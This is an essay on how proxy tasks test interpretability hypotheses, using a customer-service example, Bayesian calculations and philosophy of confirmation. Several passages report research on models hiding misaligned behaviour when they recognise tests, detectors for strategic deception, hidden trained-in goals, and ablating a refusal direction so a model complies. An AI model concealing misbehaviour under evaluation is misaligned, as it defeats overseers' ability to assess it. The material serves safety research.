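# Proxy tasks as tests of interpretability hypotheses

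## What a proxy task is and what it is asked to show

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose a network's architecture, training data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows. Training produces those rules indirectly, by adjusting billions of numerical weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls interpretability work "mechanistic" if it deals with a network's internal parts and supports its causal claims by intervening on those parts.

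It is hard to check a claim that some part of a trained network does a certain job, because the network's parts don't come labeled with their functions. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat every description of a component as a hypothesis that still needs validation, and they regret how commonly the field has confused hypotheses with conclusions. A proxy task is one way to validate such a hypothesis. Researchers pick a task whose result they can measure and use it in place of the thing they want to know about but cannot test directly.

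Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' messages. The model nearly always opens its replies to angry messages with an apology, but rarely does so for calm ones. A researcher suspects that the model has an internal representation of the customer's anger and that the apology depends on it.

### The tools

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. This list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the evidence supports this idea for some concepts. The stronger claim that every concept works this way has turned out to be false for some models.

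To look for anger, the researcher can label a thousand messages as angry or calm, record the activations each one produces in one layer, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights define a direction. An accurate probe shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. For this reason, Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic only once researchers have used its direction to intervene on the model.

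The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher deletes a component's activation while the model runs, often by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes. Activation patching instead replaces the activation with one saved from another run. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component matters for the difference between the two prompts. Patching cannot locate the components responsible for what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

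A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. For the shop's model, they could compute one by subtracting the average activations on calm messages from the average on angry messages. Adding this vector should make the model answer a calm customer as though he were angry.

Probes and steering vectors both require someone to name the concept first, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will match something a person can recognise, so that "angry customer" might turn up without anyone having looked for it. They usually score an SAE by how few features it uses and how accurately it rebuilds the activations.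 Both are internal metrics, meaning scores in interpretability's own terms with no outside task. They are precise but hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, it predicted text about as well as a model with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. That is a large loss, but the result doesn't show how large a loss would make the features useless for finding anger or deception.

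A model organism, finally, is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known property, so that they can check a method's results against the truth. For example, they could train the shop's model to apologise whenever a message mentions a refund, then see whether a colleague who hasn't been told about this can discover it. Sharkey and colleagues use the term in a second sense, borrowed from biology, for a few networks that everybody studies in depth, as biologists study fruit flies. There may be no known answer for such a network, so researchers cannot use it to check a method in the same way.

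### Hypothesis, proxy and target

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about which internal parts or representations of a model produce a behaviour, and how. An example is the claim that a direction in the fifteenth layer represents a customer's anger and causes the later layers to produce an apology. The claim that the model apologises to angry customers is not a mechanistic hypothesis, because anyone can confirm it by reading the replies.

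The target is whatever the conclusion is about. In the shop example, it is the mechanism, which nobody can observe directly. The researcher can, however, take two hundred angry messages that were not used to find the direction, subtract the direction while the model writes its replies, and count the apologies. That count is her proxy task. It takes an afternoon and produces a number, which is of no interest in itself because the shop isn't trying to make its replies ruder.

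The target of a proxy task can also be something other than a mechanism in the model at hand, such as the behavior of next year's model or a situation that researchers can't stage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a proxy for a target of this kind. In its published safety documentation for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic applies interpretability tools to questions such as whether a model was aware of being evaluated without mentioning it. The tools' answers can't be checked because nobody knows the true ones. The paper therefore proposes similar questions about why a model behaved oddly, for which an experimenter can find the truth by changing the prompt and running the model again. The paper acknowledges that doing well on these questions is useless in itself, because anyone who can run the model could get the answers that way. Success is useful for what it suggests about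 the cases that can't be checked, but only to the extent that the causes that prompt changes can reveal overlap with the causes that people want the tools to find.

A proxy task stands in for a question. Barez and colleagues use the word "proxy" differently when they describe a "proxy fidelity problem". They mean a simpler network, such as an SAE, that researchers study in place of the original.

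### Testing a hypothesis and testing a method

The count of apologies could support two different conclusions. The first is about the model, that this direction represents anger and drives the apologies. The second is about the method, that taking the difference between average activations is a good way to find directions that represent concepts. Researchers easily slip from the first to the second, but the two conclusions need different evidence.

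A claim about the model needs a prediction that could fail. If the hypothesis is right, the model should apologize to angry customers less often when the researcher subtracts the direction, and it should apologize unprompted in reply to a calm question about opening hours when she adds it. If either prediction fails, she has to drop or revise the hypothesis. Finding that activations on angry messages lie further along the direction than activations on calm ones doesn't test the hypothesis if she uses the same messages she built the direction from, because the way she built it guarantees that result.

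*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes HYVE, an automated system that builds such predictions into its procedure. HYVE uses a language model to propose what a component does. Before running any test, it writes down the prediction, the intervention, and the result that would support or refute the hypothesis. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HYVE has to propose a different one.

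A claim about the method needs a comparison with other methods. Suppose subtracting the vector removes 70 per cent of the apologies. That result is very little evidence for the method until we know how well a probe's direction, or a prompt telling the model not to apologise, works on the same messages. If those also remove 70 per cent, the task gives no reason to choose the method. Results on one concept are also weak evidence for a general claim, since a method that works for anger may fail for sarcasm.

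The claim about the model doesn't depend on whether the steering vector outperforms other techniques. A line in the prompt might work better, and the direction could still represent anger. Testing the claim about the model requires a different comparison, for example with a random direction of the same size, to rule out that any disturbance would suppress apologies. Here the researcher compares results with and without the hypothesised cause, rather than comparing competing techniques.

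*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, draws nearly the same line. It separates contributions of methodology, for which it considers baselines crucial, from contributions of understanding, for which a proxy task mainly has to confirm non-trivial predictions. In one of its examples, researchers noticed that a model trained to reason at length differed from its base model mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as where it wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. So they let the base model write, and used the reasoning model only to decide when a steering vector should push the base model to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Because the contribution was an insight about training,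 the post says there is little need to compare the technique that first pointed to those sentences with rival techniques. It still calls for baselines for the hybrid's score, because without them nobody could tell whether the recovery was impressive.

The same experiment can also provide evidence about both a model and a method. In another project from the post, researchers working with an SAE came across features that seemed to respond to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers when it would otherwise have admitted ignorance, or claim not to know the answers to easy questions. This is evidence about the model, but the team values it more as evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody was looking for. They reason that most facts about a current model have little direct use for safety, while a method may still work on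 later models.

### From functional evaluation to the North Star

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already used the term "proxy tasks" in a different sense, when discussing how to evaluate explanations. In their scheme, the strongest evidence comes from real users doing real work, such as doctors using an explanation to make diagnoses. A cheaper test gives people a simpler task, such as asking lay participants to predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. The cheapest, which they call "functionally-grounded" evaluation, involves no people. The researcher uses a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy for the quality of an explanation and shows that her method scores well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate where earlier experiments with people had validated the property, but they also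 allowed it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They also asked that researchers' claims match the type of evaluation used.

By that standard, the usual scores of an SAE are functionally grounded, and the experiments needed to validate them are largely missing. Google DeepMind reports that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and that months of improving such scores gave it little evidence about whether the technique was on track to deliver what the team wanted. It learned far more from work on outside tasks, and much of what it learned was unfavourable to SAEs. The word "proxy" has therefore nearly reversed its meaning since 2017, when a sparsity score was a typical proxy. The proxy tasks of 2025 are supposed to replace such measures.

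The more direct predecessor is the downstream task or application, for which the post cites the researcher Sam Marks. The goal of such a task can be stated without mentioning interpretability. Stopping needless apologies would qualify, but finding the part of the network that represents anger would not. Marks argues that such applications validate insights. An illusory insight should fail when somebody tries to use it, and one that solves a problem that simpler methods cannot solve in a fair comparison is less likely to be an illusion. As an example of such an illusion in interpretability, Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that some popular methods for showing which parts of an input mattered gave results that did not depend on the network being studied.

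The DeepMind team regards its own idea as extremely similar to that of a downstream task, but gives two reasons for changing the name. The first is that a downstream task helps to produce true insights, but these may be unimportant. The team therefore pairs every proxy task with a "North Star", a real goal that would help advanced AI turn out well and that researchers usually cannot study directly because it concerns models that do not exist yet. For example, if the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of course, Nanda likewise says that the objective task guards against false findings and the North Star against useless ones. The second reason is that the word "proxy" is a reminder that the task is not the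 goal, and that it may stop being a good guide if people optimise for it blindly.

A proxy task can be as small as a single sentence. Google DeepMind accepts one of the form "Based on my hypothesis, I predict intervention X will have effect Y", as long as the effect is not just another interpretability concept. On this view, reporting that a feature is causally meaningful and looks like anger would be weaker evidence than reporting that steering along it makes the model apologise to people asking about opening hours. One published example is the claim that a single direction mediates a model's refusals of harmful requests, which implies that ablating the direction should make the model comply.

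By 2026, the survey by Barez and colleagues listed this approach as one of six research orientations, calling it "pragmatic interpretability" alongside an "ambitious" orientation that still aims at complete mechanistic understanding. Some critics accept the need for outside tasks but doubt how much they prove. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would solve the proxy but fail on the target. This objection seems right. In the shop example, if all two hundred test messages are full of capitals and exclamation marks, a fall in apologies is equally consistent with a direction for anger and a direction for shouting. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need some angry messages that are written politely.

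## How a proxy result changes the probability of a hypothesis

Suppose the researcher at the shop subtracts her direction and the model then apologises in fewer than half of its replies to angry customers, down from nearly all. She predicted a fall, so she should now be more confident that the direction represents anger. The size of the increase depends on how likely the fall was if she is wrong. She can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

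The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.3 has odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If H is the hypothesis and S is success on the proxy task, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\text{not } H \mid S)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

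The left side gives the odds of H after the success, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of success if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio of 5 multiplies the odds by 5, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the success looks impressive.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio is harder to estimate than the numerator because "H is false" covers every rival explanation. The probability of success if H is false is an average over those rivals, weighted by how plausible each one was before the test. Suppose the researcher thinks that, if her direction doesn't represent anger, there is a 50 per cent chance that it represents shouting, a 20 per cent chance that any disturbance of that size would suppress apologies, and a 30 per cent chance that it does nothing relevant.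 Her test messages are full of capitals and exclamation marks. She might put the probability of success at 0.9 for shouting, 0.5 for general disturbance and 0.05 for an irrelevant direction, which gives a weighted average of 0.565. If the probability of success is also 0.9 when the direction represents anger, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6.

Now she keeps the model, the hypothesis and the intervention the same, and swaps in complaints that are angry but politely worded. A direction for shouting should make little difference to those, so the probability of success under that rival drops to perhaps 0.1. The average falls to 0.165 and the ratio rises to about 5.5.

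Better messages will not separate every pair of rival hypotheses. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches the steps the model takes to produce them. A network that has memorised the multiplication table up to twelve gives the same answers within the table as a network that multiplies, so any test that uses only those answers has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses. To tell them apart, the researcher has to test larger numbers or examine the network's intermediate steps.

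### When the proxy may not track the target

Researchers rarely have a complete list of rival hypotheses with a probability for each, but they may have a rough idea of how much to trust the proxy task overall. A proxy tracks its target when its results depend on whether the claim about the target is true. Researchers can treat "this proxy tracks its target" as a second uncertain claim alongside H.

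Suppose hypothesis H has a probability of 0.3 before the test. If the proxy tracks the target, the probability of success is 0.9 when H is true and 0.1 when H is false. If the proxy doesn't track the target, the probability of success is 0.7 either way, perhaps because the task is easy to pass for reasons unrelated to H. Suppose also that whether the proxy tracks the target is independent of whether H is true.

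Imagine 1,000 researchers in this position, half of whom have a good proxy, meaning one that tracks. H is true for 300 of them, and the 150 with a good proxy produce 135 successes while the 150 with a bad one produce 105. H is false for the other 700, and the 350 with a good proxy produce 35 successes while the 350 with a bad one produce 245. Of the 520 successes, 240 come from researchers for whom H is true. A researcher who knows only that her test succeeded should raise the probability of H from 0.30 to 0.46. The same calculation for other levels of trust gives the following results.

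| Probability that the proxy tracks | Success if H is true | Success if H is false | Likelihood ratio | H after success | Proxy tracks, after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 5.5 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |

How strongly a proxy result supports H depends on how likely the proxy is to track. A doubtful proxy still gives some evidence, but a proxy known not to track gives none. In that case, success may have a probability of 0.7 under H, but it is equally likely if H is false. Even a small doubt can weaken the evidence considerably. Lowering the probability that the proxy tracks from 100 to 90 per cent cuts the likelihood ratio from 9 to 5.5.

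Much of the weakness of the evidence comes from how easy it is to pass a proxy that doesn't track. If the chance of tracking stays at 0.5 but a proxy that doesn't track produces success only 10 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 5 instead of 2. A researcher who can't make her proxy more trustworthy can sometimes make it harder to pass by accident, which helps almost as much here.

In the last column, success lowers the probability that the proxy tracks from 0.5 to 0.33. H was unlikely to begin with, so a proxy that tracks would probably have produced a failure. Its overall chance of success was only 0.34, compared with 0.7 for one that doesn't track. Success is therefore evidence both that H is true and that the test is too easy.

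Roche and Shogenji, in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, distinguish two senses of "support". Evidence can make a hypothesis more probable, or it can make it probable enough to accept, with a threshold somewhere between a half and certainty. At even odds, the success supports H only in the first sense. H becomes much more probable but is still more likely false than true, so a paper that reports the success as confirmation would easily mislead readers.

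The example treats a bad proxy as a weighted coin. Philosophers of science have modelled unreliable instruments in the same way. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, modelled how much reports from less than fully reliable instruments support a hypothesis, and compared strategies such as repeating a measurement and calibrating the instrument. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, considers it a limitation of their model that it treats unreliable sources as randomising. This limitation matters in interpretability. Repeated runs would eventually expose a proxy that succeeded at random, but a message set full of capitals will favour the shouting direction every time. The 0.7 is best read as the researcher's uncertainty, before the test, about whether such a flaw is present and produces success, so she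 can't reuse it for each new run as though the runs were independent.

### Why support does not pass along a chain

Arguments from proxy tasks usually have several steps, and support does not always carry through from the first step to the last. For example, a lie detector's high benchmark score suggests that it recognises lies, and recognising lies suggests that it would recognise strategic deception by a more capable model. Even if both of these inferences are sound, the score may not be evidence that the detector would recognise strategic deception, and may even be evidence against it.

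*A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* (Roche, 2012) uses a pack of cards to show that probabilistic support is not always transitive. Someone draws one card at random. Learning that it is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 0.

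The same can happen with lie detectors. Google DeepMind warns of a detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so scores very well on its benchmark but misses strategic deception. In an invented example, a laboratory has 100 candidate detectors. Of these, 20 respond to deception itself, 30 respond only to explicit admissions, and 50 are useless. The benchmark consists of explicit admissions, and the pass mark is high. Of the 30 admission detectors, 27 pass. The 20 deception detectors are noisier, so only 6 of them pass, and 2 of the useless detectors pass by luck.

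Of the 35 detectors that pass, 33 (94 per cent) catch lies of some sort, compared with 50 per cent of all the candidates. Of the 50 that catch lies of some sort, 20 (40 per cent) catch strategic deception, compared with 20 per cent of all the candidates. So passing is evidence that a detector catches lies of some sort, and catching lies of some sort is evidence that it catches strategic deception. But only 6 of the 35 that pass (17 per cent) catch strategic deception, so a detector that passes is slightly less likely to catch it than one picked at random.

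Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, found a condition under which support does carry through. The middle claim B has to "screen off" A from C: once we know whether B is true, learning A makes no further difference to the probability of C. In symbols,

$$P(C \mid A, B) = P(C \mid B) \quad\text{and}\quad P(C \mid A, \text{not } B) = P(C \mid \text{not } B)$$

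The proof is short. The probability of C given A is an average of its probability when B is true and when B is false, weighted by how likely A makes each case. Screening off allows us to drop A from the two probabilities inside that average. If we then write P(C) as a similar average and subtract it, we get

$$P(C \mid A) - P(C) = \bigl[P(C \mid B) - P(C)\bigr] \times \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B)}{1 - P(B)}$$

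When A supports B and B supports C, both factors on the right are positive, so A must support C. The fraction can't exceed 1, so A raises the probability of C by at most as much as certainty about B would, and usually by less.

Screening off doesn't hold for the detectors, because passing the benchmark also depends on which kind of lie a detector responds to. Among detectors that catch some lies, 40 per cent catch strategic deception, but among those that also passed, only 18 per cent do. If screening off held, passing would raise the probability that a detector catches strategic deception from 20 to about 38 per cent.

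Roche shows that full screening off isn't necessary. A may make a further difference to the probability of C, as long as that difference never lowers it. In his example, a reliable daughter reports that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Her report supports the claim that it is a sports car, and would do so even if she had the make wrong, since a car that people mistake for a Ferrari is probably a sports car. A proxy result can be useful in the same way. Its users need to ask whether, among methods or hypotheses that are right about the proxy, those that are also right about the target are more likely to succeed.

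Success on a proxy task is bound to strengthen a rival hypothesis that would produce the same result. In an example that Roche and Shogenji adapt from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a visitor to a zoo sees what looks like a zebra. This makes it more probable that the animal is a zebra, which would rule out a mule painted to look like one. But it also makes the painted mule more probable, since a painted mule would look the same. A similar thing happened among the 1,000 researchers. Success raised the probability of the combination "H is false and the proxy doesn't track" from 0.35 to 0.47, slightly more than the probability of H. The combination that became less probable was "H is false and the proxy tracks".

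### Auxiliary assumptions and severe tests

The claim that a proxy tracks its target combines several assumptions. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1904–5 that a physicist never tests an isolated hypothesis, only a whole group of them, in a passage quoted in Gillies's *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis has testable consequences only together with background beliefs and auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, one of those may be wrong instead of the hypothesis being tested, and if it succeeds, the reason may be a mistaken auxiliary assumption.

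The shop's researcher can treat a fall in apologies as evidence about anger only if she makes some assumptions that are not part of her hypothesis. She has to assume that her script detects apologies, that "so sorry" and "we regret" both count as apologies, that the edited model's replies are otherwise normal, and that the test messages resemble what customers really send.

Interpreting an intervention also requires assumptions, because the measured effect combines the role of the part that researchers targeted with the reaction of the rest of the system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's song immediately, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had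 disrupted circuits further downstream, so the immediate effect was a poor guide to what the region itself does. In language models, the measured effect can instead understate what a component does, because later components partly compensate when researchers ablate some attention heads (components that move information between words).

Such an assumption can go unnoticed in an influential paper. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) gives the example of a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who used activation patching to identify a circuit in the language model GPT-2 without stating the assumptions their claim depended on. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that a naive form of patching can produce an illusion in which the patched direction is not the one the behaviour depends on. The 2026 paper proposes that anyone who makes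 a causal claim should list its assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if they failed. This is a sensible response to Duhem, because researchers can state their assumptions even though they can't test all of them at once.

*Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) offers a more ambitious, Bayesian response. It argues that even when evidence can only test a group of hypotheses together, one can compute how the probability of each should change. The worked example is a small calculation of this kind, in which H rises to 0.46 and trust in the proxy falls to 0.33. But the result depends on the prior for H. If that prior is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the same success raises trust in the proxy from 0.50 to 0.54. Success raises trust in the proxy only when the prior for H is above 0.75. An enthusiast and a sceptic about H can therefore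 apply the same rule to the same successful test and reach opposite views about whether the test was any good.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who discusses the Bayesian claim to have solved Duhem's problem in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), emphasises the need for severe tests. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises her view as saying that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have detected a flaw if there had been one. The paper applies this idea to algorithms that are meant to predict one thing but may be predicting another. It treats "this algorithm predicts what we intended" as a hypothesis and proposes a test that an algorithm predicting the wrong thing will probably fail.

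In the worked example, a proxy that is certain to track has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false hypothesis. That chance falls to 84, 60 and 42 per cent as the probability of tracking falls to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. These figures don't depend on the prior probability of H, so the enthusiast and the sceptic can agree on them if they agree on how far to trust the proxy. A high chance of exposing false hypotheses doesn't by itself make a pass strong evidence. If a task is so hard that true hypotheses pass 2 per cent of the time and false ones 1 per cent, it exposes 99 per cent of the false ones, but a pass only doubles the odds of H.

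A Google DeepMind experiment illustrates what makes a test severe. Steering with SAE features made a model invent answers or say it didn't know. On its face, this is weak evidence that the model represents its own knowledge. As the team admits, there are many ways to find some steering vector that interferes with "I don't know", so a search for one would probably succeed even if the model had no such representation. The team considers its result more interesting because the search that found these features made no reference to refusing to answer, so an effect on refusals was far from guaranteed.

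Hu and colleagues give similar advice for claims about what a component does. Researchers should state the operation they think it performs, then work out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. The last prediction is easy to neglect. If the shop's direction represents anger, subtracting it should not change the model's answer about opening hours, whereas a crude disturbance probably would.

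### The dispute over the pragmatic criterion

Google DeepMind proposes that researchers choose a proxy task only if success on it would make them really believe they had made progress on their North Star. This means they should expect success to have a likelihood ratio well above 1 for the claim they care about.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that this criterion "implicitly assumes what it seeks to avoid". The criterion is attractive because it lets researchers measure progress by results without asking what a method has found inside the model. But success on the proxy is informative only to the extent that the method has identified structure that matters beyond the proxy's data, and that is a claim about what is inside the model. They therefore require a proxy to rule out rivals that solve it but fail on the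 target.

They call this a requirement of identifiability, which concerns whether the available evidence singles out one answer or leaves several that fit equally well. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, so telling them apart takes a magnet. A researcher could succeed at any number of proxy tasks that amount to weighing the filings and learn nothing about which one is magnetic.

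The DeepMind team would accept most of this. Its post warns against blindly optimising a proxy and advises researchers to keep asking how their proxy could diverge from what they care about and what happens on a different distribution of data. The post also gives rival explanations for results that the team admires. When Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to zero, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The obvious explanation is that awareness of being tested had been hiding the misbehaviour, but the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have created the misbehaviour. The team doubts this happened but considers it an important confounder to check. It also asks whether the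 model recognised tests or only fictional scenarios, which would matter a great deal if a future model faced a test that didn't read like fiction.

It also acknowledges a weakness in a well-known exercise in which researchers had to discover a goal that colleagues had trained into a model. A small fraction of the documents in the dataset they could access were obviously suspicious, so some of the winning solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Such a search solves the proxy but might well fail on a real hidden goal, which might not come with such documents, so the exercise would also serve as an example for Joshi and colleagues.

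So the two sides hardly differ about what makes a proxy result informative. The objection is strongest when the criterion is applied mechanically. "Would you update?" is a question about the researcher's state of mind, and an overconfident researcher will answer yes. Success on the task can't show whether her confidence in the proxy was justified, and in the worked example it should reduce that confidence. Researchers need separate evidence that the proxy tracks the hypothesis, much as medical researchers have to check that a drug's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes.

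However, the demand to "rule out" rivals is too strong if it means eliminating them. If there is an even chance that the proxy doesn't track whether H is true, success still doubles the odds of H, even though it eliminates no rival. Joshi and colleagues state their position better when they write that success is informative "only insofar as" the proxy identifies the right structure, because this wording allows for degrees.

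Researchers still disagree about what should give them confidence in a method. Joshi and colleagues want conditions under which a method provably recovers the right variables. Their example is the sparse shift autoencoder, a relative of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in one or more concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them. A user can learn from such a proof which assumption to check before relying on the method, and what sort of failure to expect if the assumption is false.

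That is valuable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. The same paper accepts that the practical question is whether the assumptions hold when people deploy the method. Someone who is only half sure that they hold is not obviously better off than someone who is half sure that her proxy tracks its target. But the first person has a more specific question to investigate. She can check whether sentiment varies independently of topic in her data, whereas "does this proxy track?" doesn't tell her what to check. The gain is smaller for the DeepMind team's North Stars, because many of them concern models that nobody has built, so nobody can inspect the data.

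The two sides also interpret the same disappointing result differently. Probes built on SAE features have often done poorly on data unlike their training data. The DeepMind team had predicted that these probes would generalise better than ordinary ones, and took the result as one reason to put less effort into SAEs. Joshi and colleagues attribute it to training data that left open which features ought to generalise, and conclude that researchers should constrain and evaluate SAEs better rather than abandon them. Whichever side is right, a proxy task with a test on shifted data revealed the problem.

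How much this matters depends on how the conclusion will be used. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) holds that a claim to have found a network's true algorithm needs evidence that singles out that algorithm, but it excludes exploratory work from its framework because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. Joshi and colleagues allow that a method that merely works might be enough for exploration, but insist that safety-critical uses require knowing why it works and when it will stop working. This seems about right. A rise in a hypothesis's probability from 0.30 to 0.46 is a good reason to spend another month on the idea, but it would not justify releasing a model because a detector had found no sign of deception.

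## Stating the hypothesis and its rivals

The claim that the shop's model represents anger in its fifteenth layer could mean only that a probe can tell angry messages from calm ones using that layer's activations. It could also mean that the model uses this information when it apologises, or that no other part of the model does the same job. Each reading has different rival hypotheses, so the researcher has to decide which one she means before she chooses a proxy task. The table lists the possible claims, roughly from weakest to strongest.

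| Claim | A result that would support it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presence: the layer contains information about anger | A probe recognises anger in new messages | Whether the model uses the information |
| Use: the model relies on that information | Apologies fall when she removes it, but not when she removes something else of the same size | What the layer does with the information |
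| Role: this part does a particular job | Effects appear where that job implies they should, and nowhere else | Whether other parts do the same job |
| Uniqueness: only this part does it | Apologies to angry customers stop without it, and a search for other routes finds none | Routes that the search missed |
| Scope: the claim holds on other inputs | The same results on new kinds of message | Kinds of message that nobody tried |

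Scope has no fixed place in the order, because researchers can extend any of the other claims to more inputs. For example, a probe that detects anger in ten languages supports a broad claim of presence but no claim of use.

The verb "represents" is a problem because readers can take it to mean almost any of these. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, report that mainstream philosophical theories of representation set three conditions. A pattern of activation must carry information about a feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to get the feature wrong. Ordinary probing provides evidence only for the first condition. They compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right instruments might be able to do it, but the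 pond doesn't represent the word.

To test the condition about error, the shop's researcher could look for calm messages that lie far along her direction, such as jokes full of mock outrage, and check whether the model apologises in reply. If it does, the model may have mistaken them for angry messages. But the direction might instead stand for strong language, in which case the model made no mistake.

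Hu and colleagues divide the problem similarly, asking which object explains the behaviour, whether the model uses the information, what role a part plays, how the roles fit together, and what stays the same across conditions. The question about the object applies even when a researcher claims only that information is present. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can decode information about a task from a population of neurons even after excluding the individually selective ones. Someone who studied only selective neurons would have missed this. The shop researcher's hypothesis therefore includes the assumption that a single direction is the right object to examine.

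How the roles fit together matters most when a hypothesis claims that only one part plays a given role. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of a motor area predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover in time. Either half could maintain the plan and help to restore the other. An experimenter who silenced only one half might have concluded that it had nothing to do with the plan. A researcher who ablates one of two redundant parts of a network could make the same mistake.

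The wording of a claim also affects its scope. SAEs trained independently on the same model can learn different individual features, while the subspaces those features occupy remain reproducible. The claim that some direction in the middle layers carries anger might therefore still hold after the SAE is retrained, even if the claim that a particular direction carries it does not.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

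The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often called the causal ladder. Joshi and colleagues explain them using a model that refuses harmful requests.

At the level of association, researchers only observe. They collect prompts, record whether the model refuses each one (y = 1) or complies (y = 0), and save the activations h of one layer. If

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

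then the activations help to predict refusal. This supports the statement that refusal is decodable from the layer. It doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might contain something that affects both these activations and the refusal.

At the level of intervention, researchers set the activations to a chosen value h̃, let the rest of the model run, and compare

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h})) \quad\text{with}\quad p(y)$$

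The "do" means that the experimenter set the value instead of waiting for it to occur. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

A counterfactual question is about a single occasion. For example, after a jailbreak works on one prompt, researchers might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that time. Joshi and colleagues argue that answering such a question requires a structural model that specifies what to hold fixed, and that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are claims about interventions.

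This seems too strict for some questions about networks. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and change a single activation, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same day. But rerunning doesn't settle whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful, because many different changes to the activations might count as recognising harm.

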